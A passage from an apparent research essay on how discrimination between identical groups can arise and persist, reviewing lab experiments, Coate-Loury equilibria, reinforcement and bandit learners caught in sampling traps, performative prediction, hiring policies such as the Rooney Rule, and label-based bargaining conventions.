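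In one session, purple workers invested much more as soon as their costs fell, but employers took about ten rounds to respond because they could not see the investments of workers they did not hire. Even then, green workers stayed ahead in both investment and hiring. Four of the six employers treated the colors differently. Two of them hired green workers but not purple ones when test results were bad, and the other two did so when results were mixed.

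In another session, the gap reversed. The new costs seemed low to purple workers and high to green ones, and purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead until the end. A classroom game ended the same way. Anderson and colleagues say that the results do not closely fit any theoretical prediction, though the session with the lasting gap resembles the Coate-Loury model. According to the website for Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, an online version of the game, outcomes without color effects are also common in class.

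An inequality created by the experimenters lasted more reliably in a simpler game, used in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021). The game has no test, and worker and firm decide at the same time. The worker profits from investing only if the firm hires, and the firm profits from hiring only if the worker invests. The experimenters first made investment so expensive for purple workers that it could never be profitable, then gave workers of both colors the same cost. In almost all sessions, firms still hired purple workers significantly less often, and purple workers still invested less.

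All players in this game could see how often players of each color had recently invested and found work, which may have helped the old pattern persist. The experiment is good evidence that people can get stuck in the worse of two outcomes and use color to choose between them. But it leaves out imperfect evidence about individuals and does not show how inequality begins.

The most relevant experiment is in *Discrimination in the Labor Market* by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), which gave neither group a disadvantage. In the version closest to Coate and Loury, each employer considered one worker at a time. A worker who invested got a good test result with probability 3/4, and one who did not got a good result with probability 1/4. The wage premium was 150, and the cost of investing ranged from 0 to 100. In theory, each color group could settle at 75% of its workers investing or at none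 investing. Like Fryer and colleagues before them, de Haan and colleagues found no systematic discrimination.

They then had one worker of each color compete for the same job, and systematic discrimination appeared. If 75% of green workers and 74% of purple workers invest, an employer that sees them separately will hire anyone with a good result, but one that has to choose between two workers with good results will always pick the green one. Ties cause the discrimination, as in Echenique and Li's promotion model. De Haan and colleagues show that equal treatment is no longer stable once workers compete.

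The feedback was weaker than the theory predicts, however. Workers of the disadvantaged color should have stopped investing, but they kept investing at a fairly high rate. A substantial minority of employers refused to consider color, even when this left them worse off, and most of the others used it only to break ties, so disadvantaged workers still benefited from a good result. Employers therefore came to treat initially equal groups unequally, but the difference in investment that would justify this was much smaller than predicted.

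Gu and Norman cite research by the economists Derek Neal and William Johnson arguing that Black workers in the United States have stronger incentives to acquire skills than white workers, the opposite of what the standard model implies. This counts against the model as an explanation of the Black-white wage gap, but the equilibrium is still logically possible because it requires only that workers respond to the standard they expect.

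*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) shows a different way for a low opinion to confirm itself. The study followed 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 working days. A computer program set the cashiers' schedules without regard to their wishes, so the same person worked under different managers on different days, more or less at random. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs North African names with words for bad workers.

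Cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names performed worse on days with more biased managers. They were absent more often, left earlier, scanned more slowly and took longer between customers. Glover and colleagues estimate that the bias cost them 2.5% of their pay. To account for managers who were worse at their job in general, the comparison measures the drop in these cashiers' performance against any drop among the other cashiers under the same managers.

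Biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers. These cashiers were less likely to remember the biased managers later, but did not report that the managers disliked them. Glover and colleagues point out that lost training can't explain the results, since a cashier's skills do not vary with the manager on duty. The study therefore supports the link from a manager's belief to a worker's performance, but does not test the Coate-Loury link from an expected standard to investment. The managers were also already biased, so the study can't show how such a belief might arise when the groups are identical.

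None of this would have been visible from the store records alone. On average, minority cashiers served about as many customers as the others (the 2% difference was insignificant), but under unbiased managers they served 9% more. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm may have held minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected them to perform as they did under biased managers.

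## Would reinforcement learners reach the unequal outcome?

In the worked example, green workers can face a lenient standard and blue workers a strict one, and nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. This outcome is therefore an equilibrium, but agents who start out knowing nothing may never reach it.

A limited search turned up no experiment with reward learners on both sides of Coate and Loury's market, so the answer below is derived from the model. Some studies come close. In the trading game of Gelpí and colleagues, both sides learn, but the traders' skills are fixed. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, study a firm and a job candidate who both learn how to bargain over pay. They prove that equally good candidates can end up with unequal pay, depending on where the learning starts and how the algorithm breaks ties. Because the candidates remain equally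 good throughout, the unequal pay reflects a convention about how to split the money rather than a self-fulfilling belief.

### From one round to the next

Coate and Loury turn their equilibrium condition into an adjustment rule, in which the share of a group that trains under the current standard becomes employers' next belief about that group. In the worked example, a belief of 3/7, or about 43%, separates the two outcomes. A group will therefore stay in the good outcome, where 60% trains, even if employers underestimate that share by up to 17 percentage points, and in the bad outcome, where 33% trains, even if they overestimate it by up to 9.

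The rule assumes that employers know the true share and that workers respond fully within one round. It also has no randomness, so two groups that start with the same belief stay equal. Learners have to estimate the share from experience, and their errors can make equal groups diverge.

### How a small sample can split two groups

Suppose 60% of each group trains and all employers share one estimate for each color, taken from ten workers in the latest round. Lenient employers see results only for the workers they accept, but they reject only clear fails, who are certain to be unqualified, so they can work out who was qualified. The estimate falls below 3/7 if at most four of the ten are qualified, which has probability 0.17. Exactly one of the two groups falls below 3/7 about 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). Employers then become strict with that group, and only 33% of it trains in the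 next round.

Strict employers no longer see how workers with unclear results would have done. An employer that knew the test's error rates could still infer the share of workers who are trained from the number of clear fails. A simple reward learner can't do this because it stores only the average reward of each action, so its low estimate doesn't change.

If a group that falls never recovers, the group that hasn't fallen still faces the same risk in every round. After four rounds, exactly one group has fallen in half of all runs. After twenty rounds, that share is only 5%, because both groups have usually fallen by then. Small samples can therefore cause temporary inequality that ends with both groups in the bad outcome.

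Recovery by luck is possible if employers also learn whether the workers they rejected were qualified. The size of the sample then makes a large difference:

| Workers behind each new estimate | Chance per round of falling from the good outcome | Chance per round of recovering from the bad one | Share of time in the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 21% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2.8% | 99% |

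With samples of ten, each group moves back and forth between outcomes, and the groups are in different outcomes about half the time. With samples of 100, a group is much more likely to recover than to fall, because the dividing line is closer to 33% than to 60%.

The outcome also depends on the employers sharing one estimate. If a very large number of employers each drew their own ten workers every round, their errors would mostly cancel out, because some would be strict with each group and others lenient. Both groups would then settle at about 50% trained, wherever they started. If each employer drew 100 workers instead, most would reach the same conclusion, and a group could again settle at either 60% or about 35%. A single unlucky sample can therefore affect a simulation more when all employers use one network than when they learn separately.

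### How long the learners remember

*The Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Blume, 2004) studies these movements in a simplified version of Coate and Loury's market with only one group of workers. A few have the skill for free, a few can never acquire it, and the rest can acquire it at a fixed cost. Only the firms learn, from the workers they hire, while workers correctly predict what the firms will do.

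If firms remember only recent hires, the market keeps switching between a good and a bad outcome. As the market grows, it switches less often and spends almost all its time in one of the two, regardless of where it began. If firms instead give equal weight to everything they have seen, the market eventually settles permanently on one outcome. Either outcome is possible, but a large market is almost certain to settle on the one closer to the firms' first beliefs.

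Short memories should therefore lead two separate but identical groups to spend most of their time in the same outcome, while long memories could keep them in different outcomes permanently. The running estimate described earlier, with a fixed learning rate η, lies between Blume's two cases because old experiences fade gradually. With η = 0.1, an experience loses half its weight after about seven more experiences. Blume leaves open how slowly memories must fade for history to have a permanent effect.

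The published version, Blume (2006), points out that a policy can change which outcome the market favors in the long run even if both outcomes remain equilibria. Knowing the equilibria is therefore not enough to predict which one learners will reach.

### Starting from random behavior

The employers in the opening example start by accepting and rejecting workers at random. While they do, workers gain nothing from training, because qualified workers are no more likely to be accepted than unqualified ones. If half of each group trains at first and a tenth of the workers reconsider in each round, the trained share of each group falls to 45% after one round and 40.5% after two, which is below the dividing line. Employers that take longer than two rounds to learn may find both groups already in the range where strictness is the better policy.

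Employers would probably learn how to treat clear results quickly, though, because accepting a clear pass always earns 0.8 and accepting a clear fail always loses 1. Suppose they have learned this but still accept unclear results at random half the time. A qualified worker is then accepted with probability 2/3 and an unqualified one with probability 0.2, so training is worth 0.47 and 47% of each group will train. This share is just above the line, so the employers should then become lenient.

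But employers still have to learn whether to accept unclear results, and that is hard. With 47% trained, accepting an unclear result earns only 0.07 on average, while each hire brings either +0.8 or −1. Even after 170 such hires, the typical error in an employer's average is as large as the 0.07 the employer is trying to detect. Whether accepting unclear results seems worthwhile therefore depends largely on luck at this stage, and the luck is independent for each color. Two identical groups are especially likely to diverge at this point, before employers have settled on a standard for either.

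### When exploration comes too late

Once only 33% of blue workers train, the employers' low estimate of them is true, so exploration has no false belief to correct. Accepting a blue worker with an unclear result loses 0.18 on average, so an employer that tries a few such workers will lose money and conclude that it was right to be strict.

Random exploration can make things worse by weakening the incentive to train. Suppose that, as in Murphy's example, every employer ignores the test in a tenth of its decisions and tosses a coin instead. Those decisions treat qualified and unqualified workers alike, so they reduce the gain from training by a tenth. The trained share falls from 33% to 30% under the strict standard and from 60% to 54% under the lenient one. If employers acted at random more than 29% of the time, the good outcome would disappear.

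If employers explored only by accepting workers with unclear results, they would at least give workers more reason to train. If all employers accepted 10% of blue workers with unclear results, the share of blue workers who train would rise from 33% to 36%. To raise that share above 3/7, employers would have to accept about 36% of blue workers with unclear results, and keep doing so until the workers responded.

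Exploration can still help if it happens early. Suppose that an unlucky sample makes employers strict with a group that trains at 60%, and that a tenth of its workers reconsider in each round:

| Rounds since employers became strict | Share of the group that trains | Average profit from accepting an unclear result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 43% | about 0 |
| 20 | 37% | −0.12 |
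| Long run | 33% | −0.18 |

During the first few rounds, the employers are in a sampling trap, and trial hires would show them that their estimate is wrong. After ten rounds, the same trial hires would confirm the estimate, because the workers have adapted to it and made it accurate. The outcome therefore depends on whether the employers check their estimate before the workers adapt. They have little time to do so if the workers learn quickly, but a brief error is harmless if the workers learn slowly.

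Blume finds another way experiments can backfire. Some firms in the model value skilled workers so highly that they always hire. This gives workers a chance to prove themselves, but as long as these firms are too few to make training worthwhile, they mainly supply more evidence that most workers are unskilled. A lucky run of good hires, which might have changed the other firms' minds, becomes less likely as the sample grows.

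In one of Blume's examples, a tenth of workers are skilled without having to train, a tenth can't learn, and ordinary firms hire only if they expect at least 70% of workers to be skilled. A large market with short memories then tends toward the good outcome if fewer than about 22% of firms always hire, and toward the bad one if the share is slightly higher. If enough firms always hire, workers have a reason to train whatever the other firms do, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

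### Patience, market power and critical mass

An employer with no competitors can earn more by changing its standard and waiting for workers to respond. Suppose it has been strict with blue workers and now becomes lenient, and workers respond after one round. In the first round, only 33% are qualified and the employer breaks even, giving up the 0.09 per worker it would have earned by staying strict. From the next round on, 60% are qualified and it earns 0.32 per worker, which is 0.23 more than before.

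Whether this pays depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the learner values later rewards. With δ = 0.9, a reward in the next round is worth 90% of the same reward now. The change pays if

0.23 × δ / (1 − δ) > 0.09

which holds if δ is above about 0.28. Even a rather impatient employer should therefore make the change.

A learner needs more patience if workers respond slowly. If 10% of them reconsider in each round, δ must be above 0.79, and if only 1% do, it must be above 0.97. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) describes such a gradual response, in which new workers choose their training based on the hiring policy in place when they enter the market, while older workers retire.

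A high discount factor isn't enough, however. If the program treats each hire as a separate task that ends when the worker's quality becomes known, it never learns that a lenient standard now leads to better applicants later. The reward for accepting a blue worker comes partly from other blue workers, several rounds later. To discover that reward, the program has to try a lenient standard for long enough to see how workers respond, and compare the overall results of different standards instead of the results of single hires.

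With many employers, patience helps little unless those making up at least the critical 36% of the market are lenient at the same time. Suppose there are fifty employers of equal size, and each independently tries leniency for a whole round with probability 5%. At least eighteen would have to try it in the same round, which would happen about once in 70 billion rounds. If fewer tried it, they would earn less than their strict competitors and learn to stop. Employers also have little incentive to go first, because they can let others take the early losses and then hire the better-trained workers.

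### Employers that anticipate the response

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. In repeated retraining, a common approach, the learner finds the best policy for the current population, applies it, and then finds the best policy for the population that results. If this process settles, it reaches a stable policy, which is the best one for the population it has produced. A performatively optimal policy is instead the best one after accounting for how each policy would change the population.

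Coate and Loury's adjustment rule is a form of repeated retraining. In the worked example, being lenient with green workers and strict with blue ones is stable, because each standard is the employer's best choice given how that group has responded to it. The performatively optimal policy is to be lenient with both groups, since leniency earns the employer more once workers have responded.

In *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) prove more general results for this market. If wages are high, a good hire is worth much more than a bad one costs, and no test result is conclusive, then every optimal policy produces more skilled workers and a higher profit than any stable policy. In the worked example a clear fail is conclusive, which is why the lenient standard can be both stable and optimal.

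The equality results assume that a test separates skilled from unskilled workers almost perfectly, and that the employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one. If wages are high enough and some further conditions hold, nearly everyone in one group trains and nobody in the other does under some stable policies. But under every optimal policy the gap between the groups is close to zero, because the employer faces the same problem with each group and has no reason to leave either untrained.

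This doesn't mean that the workers are better off. Somerstep and colleagues consider the extreme case of an employer that loses nothing from a bad hire. An employer that only reacts to the current population accepts everyone, so nobody trains. With the wages and test from the worked example, every worker would receive the full wage of 1 and pay no training cost. An employer that anticipates the workers' response would reject those who clearly fail the test, to make training worthwhile. It would earn 0.48 per worker instead of nothing, but the workers' average payoff would drop to 0.58.

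Simulations by Somerstep and colleagues show the same conflict in a market where skill varies continuously. With a flat wage, employers who anticipate workers' responses earn more and a larger share of workers become qualified, but workers are worse off on average after training costs.

In further simulations, employers compete over wages and the groups affect each other. Anticipation generally raises skill there too, but the disparities between the groups are about as large as under stable policies. The equality result therefore depends on features of the simpler market. These groups had different training costs from the start, however, so the simulations don't show that anticipation fails when the groups are identical.

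It is also unclear how a learner would find the optimal policy. Somerstep and colleagues' algorithm is given how workers respond to a policy and how skill affects test results, and they describe learning without knowledge of the response as an open problem. A reinforcement learner normally starts without either piece of information. If it updates after every hire, it behaves much more like a model that is repeatedly retrained, so it could still reach the unequal outcome.

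### When a decision-maker sees more than a test score

Employers in Coate and Loury's model see only one test result for each applicant, but a learning system may use many features. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to this case. In the extended model, an institution repeatedly updates its rule for accepting people, and people decide whether to become qualified based on how the current rule treats their group. The institution has unlimited data, so it makes no sampling errors.

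A single group can provably have several equilibria when the evidence is imperfect, however many features the institution sees. The multiple outcomes in Coate and Loury's model therefore don't depend on its use of a single score.

Liu and colleagues also find inequality when the institution must use the same rule for everyone. In one of their settings, each group has a rule that would identify its qualified members perfectly, but no single rule works perfectly for both groups. The groups are mirror images, so neither is harder to assess. Suppose that the two ideal rules are lines at 60 degrees to each other, that training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the wage is 0.9. A rule halfway between the two would lead 60% of each group to become qualified, while a rule tailored to one group would lead 90% of that group and 30% of the other to become qualified.

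The halfway outcome is an unstable equilibrium. If a good decision gains more than a bad one loses, the institution does best to tailor its rule to the group with more qualified members, so any small lead grows until the rule fits one group perfectly. If a bad decision loses more than a good one gains, the institution keeps switching its rule to the group with fewer qualified members, and the advantage alternates between the groups indefinitely.

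The qualified members of these groups look different to the institution, so the groups are not identical in the sense required here. Liu and colleagues note that if the features had the same distribution in both groups, one rule for everyone would produce equal qualification rates. Inequality can arise between identical groups only if the decision-maker uses the group label.

Separate rules for each group solve the problem if each group can be assessed perfectly, but when the evidence is imperfect, they let each group settle into its own equilibrium, as in Coate and Loury's market. Liu and colleagues simulated this with score distributions from a dataset of about 300,000 US credit records and invented training costs. When the costs were evenly spread, separate rules changed the final qualification rates by less than three percentage points. When the costs were chosen to create several stable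 outcomes, the effect depended on the starting qualification rates, some of which led one group to a much lower final rate than it would have reached under a shared rule.

Repeated updates may not reach a better equilibrium even when one exists. Liu and colleagues prove that making training cheaper creates an equilibrium in which more people qualify. But when they cut one group's average training cost very far in the simulation, the group's qualification rate began to cycle instead of settling at the better equilibrium, and its average rate fell.

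## Can a false belief about a group survive when the groups never differ?

Suppose workers in the simulated market can no longer choose whether to train, and the same share of blue and green workers is qualified whatever an employer does. Hiring is then a bandit problem, but the employer can still fall into a sampling trap if it stops hiring from one group before it has learned what share of that group is qualified.

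### How one bad hire can end the trials

Let 80% of each group be qualified. With rewards of +1 for a qualified hire and −1 for an unqualified one, accepting a worker of either color is worth 0.6 on average. To keep things simple, there is no test. The employer tries one worker of each color and then keeps accepting workers from a group as long as its average result with that group isn't below zero. One run might begin like this:

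| Round | Green worker | Average for green | Blue worker | Average for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted, qualified | 1 | accepted, unqualified | −1 |
| 2 | accepted, unqualified | 0 | rejected | −1 |
| 3 | accepted, qualified | 0.33 | rejected | −1 |
| 4 | accepted, qualified | 0.5 | rejected | −1 |
| 5 | accepted, qualified | 0.6 | rejected | −1 |

Each color has produced one bad hire, but the bad green hire came after a good one. The employer's average for blue workers comes from a single person, and it will stay at −1 because only another blue hire could change it. This employer permanently stops hiring from a given group with probability 0.25, and in four out of five of those cases it stops after the first hire. In 37.5% of runs, it ends up hiring from only one of the two groups.

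A running estimate with a fixed learning rate does worse in the long run, because past good results gradually lose weight. With η = 0.1, five bad hires in a row lower a correct estimate from 0.6 to below zero. An employer that never explores will therefore eventually stop hiring from both groups.

Overestimates correct themselves. If the first blue worker had been qualified, the employer's average would have started at 1. It would then have hired more blue workers, and their results would have pulled the average down towards 0.6.

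Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They propose that it explains why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners that keep sampling an option they think is inferior, but less often.

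Trial hires can free the employer from the trap. If it accepts 5% of the blue workers it would otherwise reject, its average for blue will rise back to zero after a mean of about 33 more blue applicants, and it will resume normal hiring.

### When firms share their records

Real employers also see information about each applicant, such as exam scores and reference letters. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* models a worker's skill as a weighted sum of these characteristics plus a random error. The true weights are the same for both groups, but firms don't know this. They estimate each group's weights separately from the shared records of past hires, since a reference letter might predict skill differently in different groups. If a few unlucky hires make the estimated weights for the minority too low, strong minority candidates will look mediocre.

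Whether the mistake lasts depends on how many candidates each group has. Suppose one candidate from each group applies for every job. Now and then the majority candidate is so weak that even an underestimated minority candidate looks better, gets the job and adds to the records. Komiyama and Noda prove that such hires are enough to correct the mistake in the long run.

When a job has many majority candidates, at least one nearly always looks good. With ten, only about one job in 1,000 will have no majority candidate with above-average characteristics. Komiyama and Noda study hiring with one minority candidate per job and a single visible characteristic. In this setting, if the number of majority candidates exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms (about ten for 1,000 firms), there is a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority after the initial trials. This chance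 shrinks very slowly, if at all, as the number of firms grows.

Komiyama and Noda measure regret, the total skill firms lose compared with always hiring the candidate who would look best if they knew the true weights. If one candidate in eleven belongs to the minority and the groups are equally skilled, the best candidate is a minority worker in one job out of eleven. Firms that never hire from the minority lose something each time this happens, so their total loss grows in proportion to the number of firms, which is called linear regret. With one candidate from each group, regret grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of firms. A hundred times as many firms would then lose about ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much each.

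The simulations agree with the proofs. Komiyama and Noda ran each setting 4,000 times, with 1,000 firms and two minority candidates per job. Permanent underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent as their number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

The groups have the same skills and no record of past inequality. But the smaller group is much more likely to lose, so a programmer who wants to rule out every asymmetry must also make the groups the same size.

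### Subsidies and the Rooney Rule

Komiyama and Noda consider a subsidy to encourage trial hires. It is based on the upper confidence bound, a standard bandit method that judges each option by the highest value still plausible given the data. If firms estimate a candidate's skill at 4 but the data are consistent with anything up to 7, the government pays 3 to the firm that hires the candidate. The subsidy is largest for groups that firms know little about, and it shrinks as firms gather more data.

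With this subsidy, regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of firms, whatever the sizes of the groups. But the government has to keep paying forever, and the total cost may grow at the same rate. Komiyama and Noda propose a hybrid rule that stops the payment once the uncertainty falls below a threshold. By then, firms know enough about the minority that the ordinary variation among candidates keeps them learning. Regret grows no faster than before, and the total subsidy barely grows with the number of firms. In the simulations, the hybrid rule cost much less and led to better hires, probably because firms made fewer unnecessary trials.

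The Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League introduced for senior coaching jobs, requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. It needs no subsidy. In Komiyama and Noda's version, a firm interviews two finalists, learns something new about each and hires one. Without the rule, both finalists may come from the majority every time. The rule gives a minority candidate the chance to outweigh a low estimate with a strong interview, and hiring that candidate improves the firm's records on the minority group. The rule works well only if interviews are informative.

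The rule also has a drawback that better information can't remove. In a large majority pool, the second-best candidate is often better than the best candidate from a small minority, but that person gets no interview under the rule. Regret therefore grows linearly even if firms know the true weights, and in the simulations it was higher than with no policy. Dropping the rule after 100 hires solved this problem, and hiring was fairer and regret lower than with no policy. Komiyama and Noda conclude that affirmative action against a sampling trap should be temporary.

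### Employers that value what they learn

Long-lived employers should be harder to trap than short-lived firms. Lepage (2020), in *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, finds that such employers can still get stuck. They know the average productivity of group A but are unsure about group B, and their first estimate of B is correct. Each employer hires one worker per period and learns only from its own hires. After each B hire, it updates its estimate:

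new estimate = (weight × first estimate + total output of B hires) / (weight + number of B hires)

Suppose the employer's first estimate of a B worker's output is 100 and has the weight of one hire. If the first B worker produces 80, the estimate drops to 90. At equal wages, the employer then expects to lose 10 by hiring another B worker instead of an A worker, and will do so only if the information is worth more than that. Another bad result would raise the expected loss and make the information less valuable, because one more hire would be less likely to change the employer's mind. After enough bad results, even a patient employer stops hiring B workers.

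In the long run, the employers that keep hiring from B learn how productive B workers really are, and all the others underestimate them. Each employer hires one worker, so the share of mistaken employers equals the share of A workers. If B makes up 20% of the workforce, 80% of employers end up mistaken. B's wage depends on the least willing employer needed to hire all B workers, and it can stay below what those workers produce. Competition drives mistaken employers out of business more often than others, but the discrimination can persist anyway, contrary to what Aigner and Cain expected.

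These beliefs last only because the employer has stopped hiring from B, so Lepage calls them "not self-confirmed, but endogenously self-sustained." However, the employers start out knowing more about group A, and this determines which group suffers.

Some evidence suggests that real managers behave this way. Benson and Lepage (2025) find that managers' chance experiences, good and bad, influence the race of the people they hire later. Early bad experiences with Black workers lead to especially large and lasting drops in Black hiring, as the hot stove effect predicts. But these managers worked in a society with a long history of racial inequality, so the study can't show what would happen without that history.

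### Jobs that reveal failures and jobs that reveal successes

A very small mistake about a group can be enough if the job mainly reveals failures. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) consider an employer that repeatedly assigns a task to one of two workers. Each worker is good with the same probability p, but the employer believes the blue worker's probability is slightly lower, so it starts with the green worker.

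In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, employers mostly notice rare successes. Every day without one lowers the employer's opinion of the green worker, which soon falls to its opinion of the blue worker, and the two then share the task. In other jobs, such as flying an airliner, employers mostly notice rare failures. Every day without one raises the employer's opinion of the green worker, so the blue worker has to wait until the green one fails. The blue worker's expected lifetime earnings, as a fraction of the green worker's, are then

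(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r)

where λ is the rate at which a bad worker's failures occur and r is the rate at which the workers discount future pay. If p is 0.5 and bad workers fail almost immediately, the blue worker still earns only about half as much, because a good green worker never gives up the task. The size of the employer's mistake doesn't appear in the formula.

### When the first choice works out

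People also form false beliefs about groups they have had no bad experiences with. In an online game designed by Bai et al. (2022), players tried to build a small business in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, they asked a member of one of four groups for help and earned a cent if the person helped. Members of every group helped 90% of the time. Some players chose which group to ask, while for others the program chose each group equally often.

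The table lists each player's groups from best to worst in that player's eyes, averaged across players:

| Players | Meetings with each group | Estimated successes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, own choices | 22, 10, 7, 5 | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| Experiment 1, even choices by the program | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| Experiment 2, own choices | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| Experiment 2, even choices by the program | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 90, 84, 77, 68 |
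| Experiment 2, watching another player's choices and results | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 89, 75, 65, 54 |

Ranking the groups separately for each player creates some gap from noise alone, so the players who met all groups equally often serve as the baseline. In the first experiment, the gap between the best and worst group was 44 points for players who chose whom to meet and 17 for those who didn't. The second experiment was much larger and found a weaker effect, with gaps of 32 and 22 points. Players who only watched someone else's choices and results formed stereotypes at least as strong, which suggests that the uneven sample caused the stereotypes, rather than the feeling of being in control.

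Bai et al. explain the result with Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. A program using this method draws a plausible success rate for each group, based on its experience so far, and picks the group with the highest draw. Its initial estimate is 0.5 for every group. One success raises the estimate for the chosen group to 0.67 and a second raises it to 0.75, while the other groups stay at 0.5. In simulations of the game, the program concentrated on one group and underestimated the rest, much as people did.

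This program explores and is good at earning rewards, but correcting these beliefs would not increase its reward. All four groups help equally often, so it loses nothing by neglecting three of them. The employer in the first example, by contrast, loses 0.6 on average whenever it turns a blue worker away.

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, describes a later game with 20 real jobs, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. The 1,310 participants either hired members of the same four groups or watched someone hire at random. Again, every hire had a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job. People who made their own choices sorted the groups into different kinds of jobs and saw larger differences in competence and trustworthiness between the groups than people who watched random hiring. One player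 mostly hired Aimas for high-status jobs that require trust and Rekus for low-status jobs that don't, and came to see Aimas as competent and trustworthy and Rekus as neither.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play the same game, measures this sorting on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 2 means each group works in only one of four types of job. Human players scored 0.84, compared with 0.25 for random hiring.

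In another experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried three ways to encourage exploration. They paid a bonus for hiring from neglected groups, lowered the success rate for everyone, or made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. Each made hiring more even and weakened the stereotypes. Lowering the success rate weakened them about twice as much as either of the others.

More failures helped, despite the hot stove effect, because a player who was disappointed by one group had to hire from another and so learned about it. The employer in the first example, by contrast, could reject blue workers and learn nothing.

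### How a false belief could become true

In all these cases the low opinion of the group is false. The Toma groups have a fixed success rate of 90%, and workers in the models of Komiyama and Noda and of Lepage cannot change their skills. Discrimination can therefore arise without biased data, but it doesn't create the difference between groups that would justify it. Unlike a self-fulfilling belief, the false belief would not survive enough trial hires from the neglected group.

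The false belief in a sampling trap could become self-fulfilling if the neglected workers can stop investing in their skills. Komiyama and Noda remark that the misinformation would then discourage minority workers from investing, which would worsen the inequality, but they don't model this.

In the earlier worked example, a tenth of the workers reconsider in each round. If employers wrongly become strict with blue workers, the trained share of blue workers takes ten rounds to fall from 60% to the dividing line of 3/7. If employers stop hiring blue workers altogether, blue workers gain nothing from training, and the share falls below the line after four rounds. If employers then started hiring blue workers again, they would be right to be strict.

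Only some employers have to make the mistake. If those who stop hiring blue workers account for more than about 29% of the market, the trained share will eventually fall below 3/7, and the lenient employers will then do better by becoming strict too. Employers are more likely to cross the 29% threshold if they pool their records.

Bardhi and colleagues also study a case where workers can invest before the employer chooses between them. The worker the employer expects to be better gets the task first and so gains more from investing, which can make the expectation come true. If the job reveals failures, being even slightly ahead brings a large advantage. In every equilibrium where one of two nearly identical workers is ahead, their payoffs are further apart than they would be without investment. If the job reveals successes, there is also an equilibrium in which the two end up nearly equal.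 In both kinds of job, the worker who starts slightly behind can become the favorite. But everyone's expectations are already correct in these equilibria, so the model doesn't show that learners who start with a false belief would reach them.

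## Can an arbitrary label decide who gets the larger share?

The employers described so far use color because they take it, rightly or wrongly, as a sign of quality. Color can also matter when quality is irrelevant, if two agents have to divide something and need a way to decide which one gives in.

The earlier example of two agents dividing ten coins is a version of what economists call the Nash demand game. Suppose a purple agent and a teal agent each claim 3, 5 or 7 of the coins without knowing the other's claim. As before, both get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. In each cell below, the purple agent's coins come first:

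| | Teal asks 3 | Teal asks 5 | Teal asks 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple asks 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Purple asks 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Purple asks 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If purple agents always ask teal ones for 7, a teal agent gets 3 by asking for 3 and nothing by asking for more. If teal agents always ask for 3, a purple agent does best to ask for 7. Purple asking for 7 and teal asking for 3 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Both sides asking for 5 is a third equilibrium.

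The colors have no meaning in themselves, but the unequal arrangements depend on them. In a population without labels, a single rule for everyone can't have one agent ask for 7 and its partner ask for 3. The only claim that is a best reply to itself is 5.

Agents can gradually learn an unequal arrangement from experience. A teal agent that expects a fraction h of purple agents to ask for 7 earns 5 × (1 − h) on average by asking for 5, and a guaranteed 3 by asking for 3. Once h exceeds 40%, asking for 3 earns more on average. As more teal agents ask for 3, purple agents learn that asking for 7 usually works, which gives the remaining teal agents more reason to ask for 3.

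### Classes from meaningless tags

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated this process in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, in which agents claim 30, 50 or 70% of a pie. Each agent remembers what its recent opponents of each color claimed. It assumes the next opponent of a given color will behave like the ones it remembers, and makes the claim that would earn the most on average. With a small probability, it picks a claim at random instead.

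In the main simulations by Axtell and colleagues, 50 dark and 50 light agents each remembered 20 opponents, chose at random a fifth of the time, and played about once per period. Different random starts led to different outcomes. In one run, after 150 periods, nearly everyone was splitting the pie equally, both within and between the colors. In another, after 225 periods, agents split equally with their own color, but dark agents claimed and got 70% when playing light ones. In a third run, the dark agents also dominated, while the light agents could not agree on a norm even among themselves and often lost the pie by claiming too much. Axtell and colleagues present these runs as examples and don't say how often each outcome occurs.

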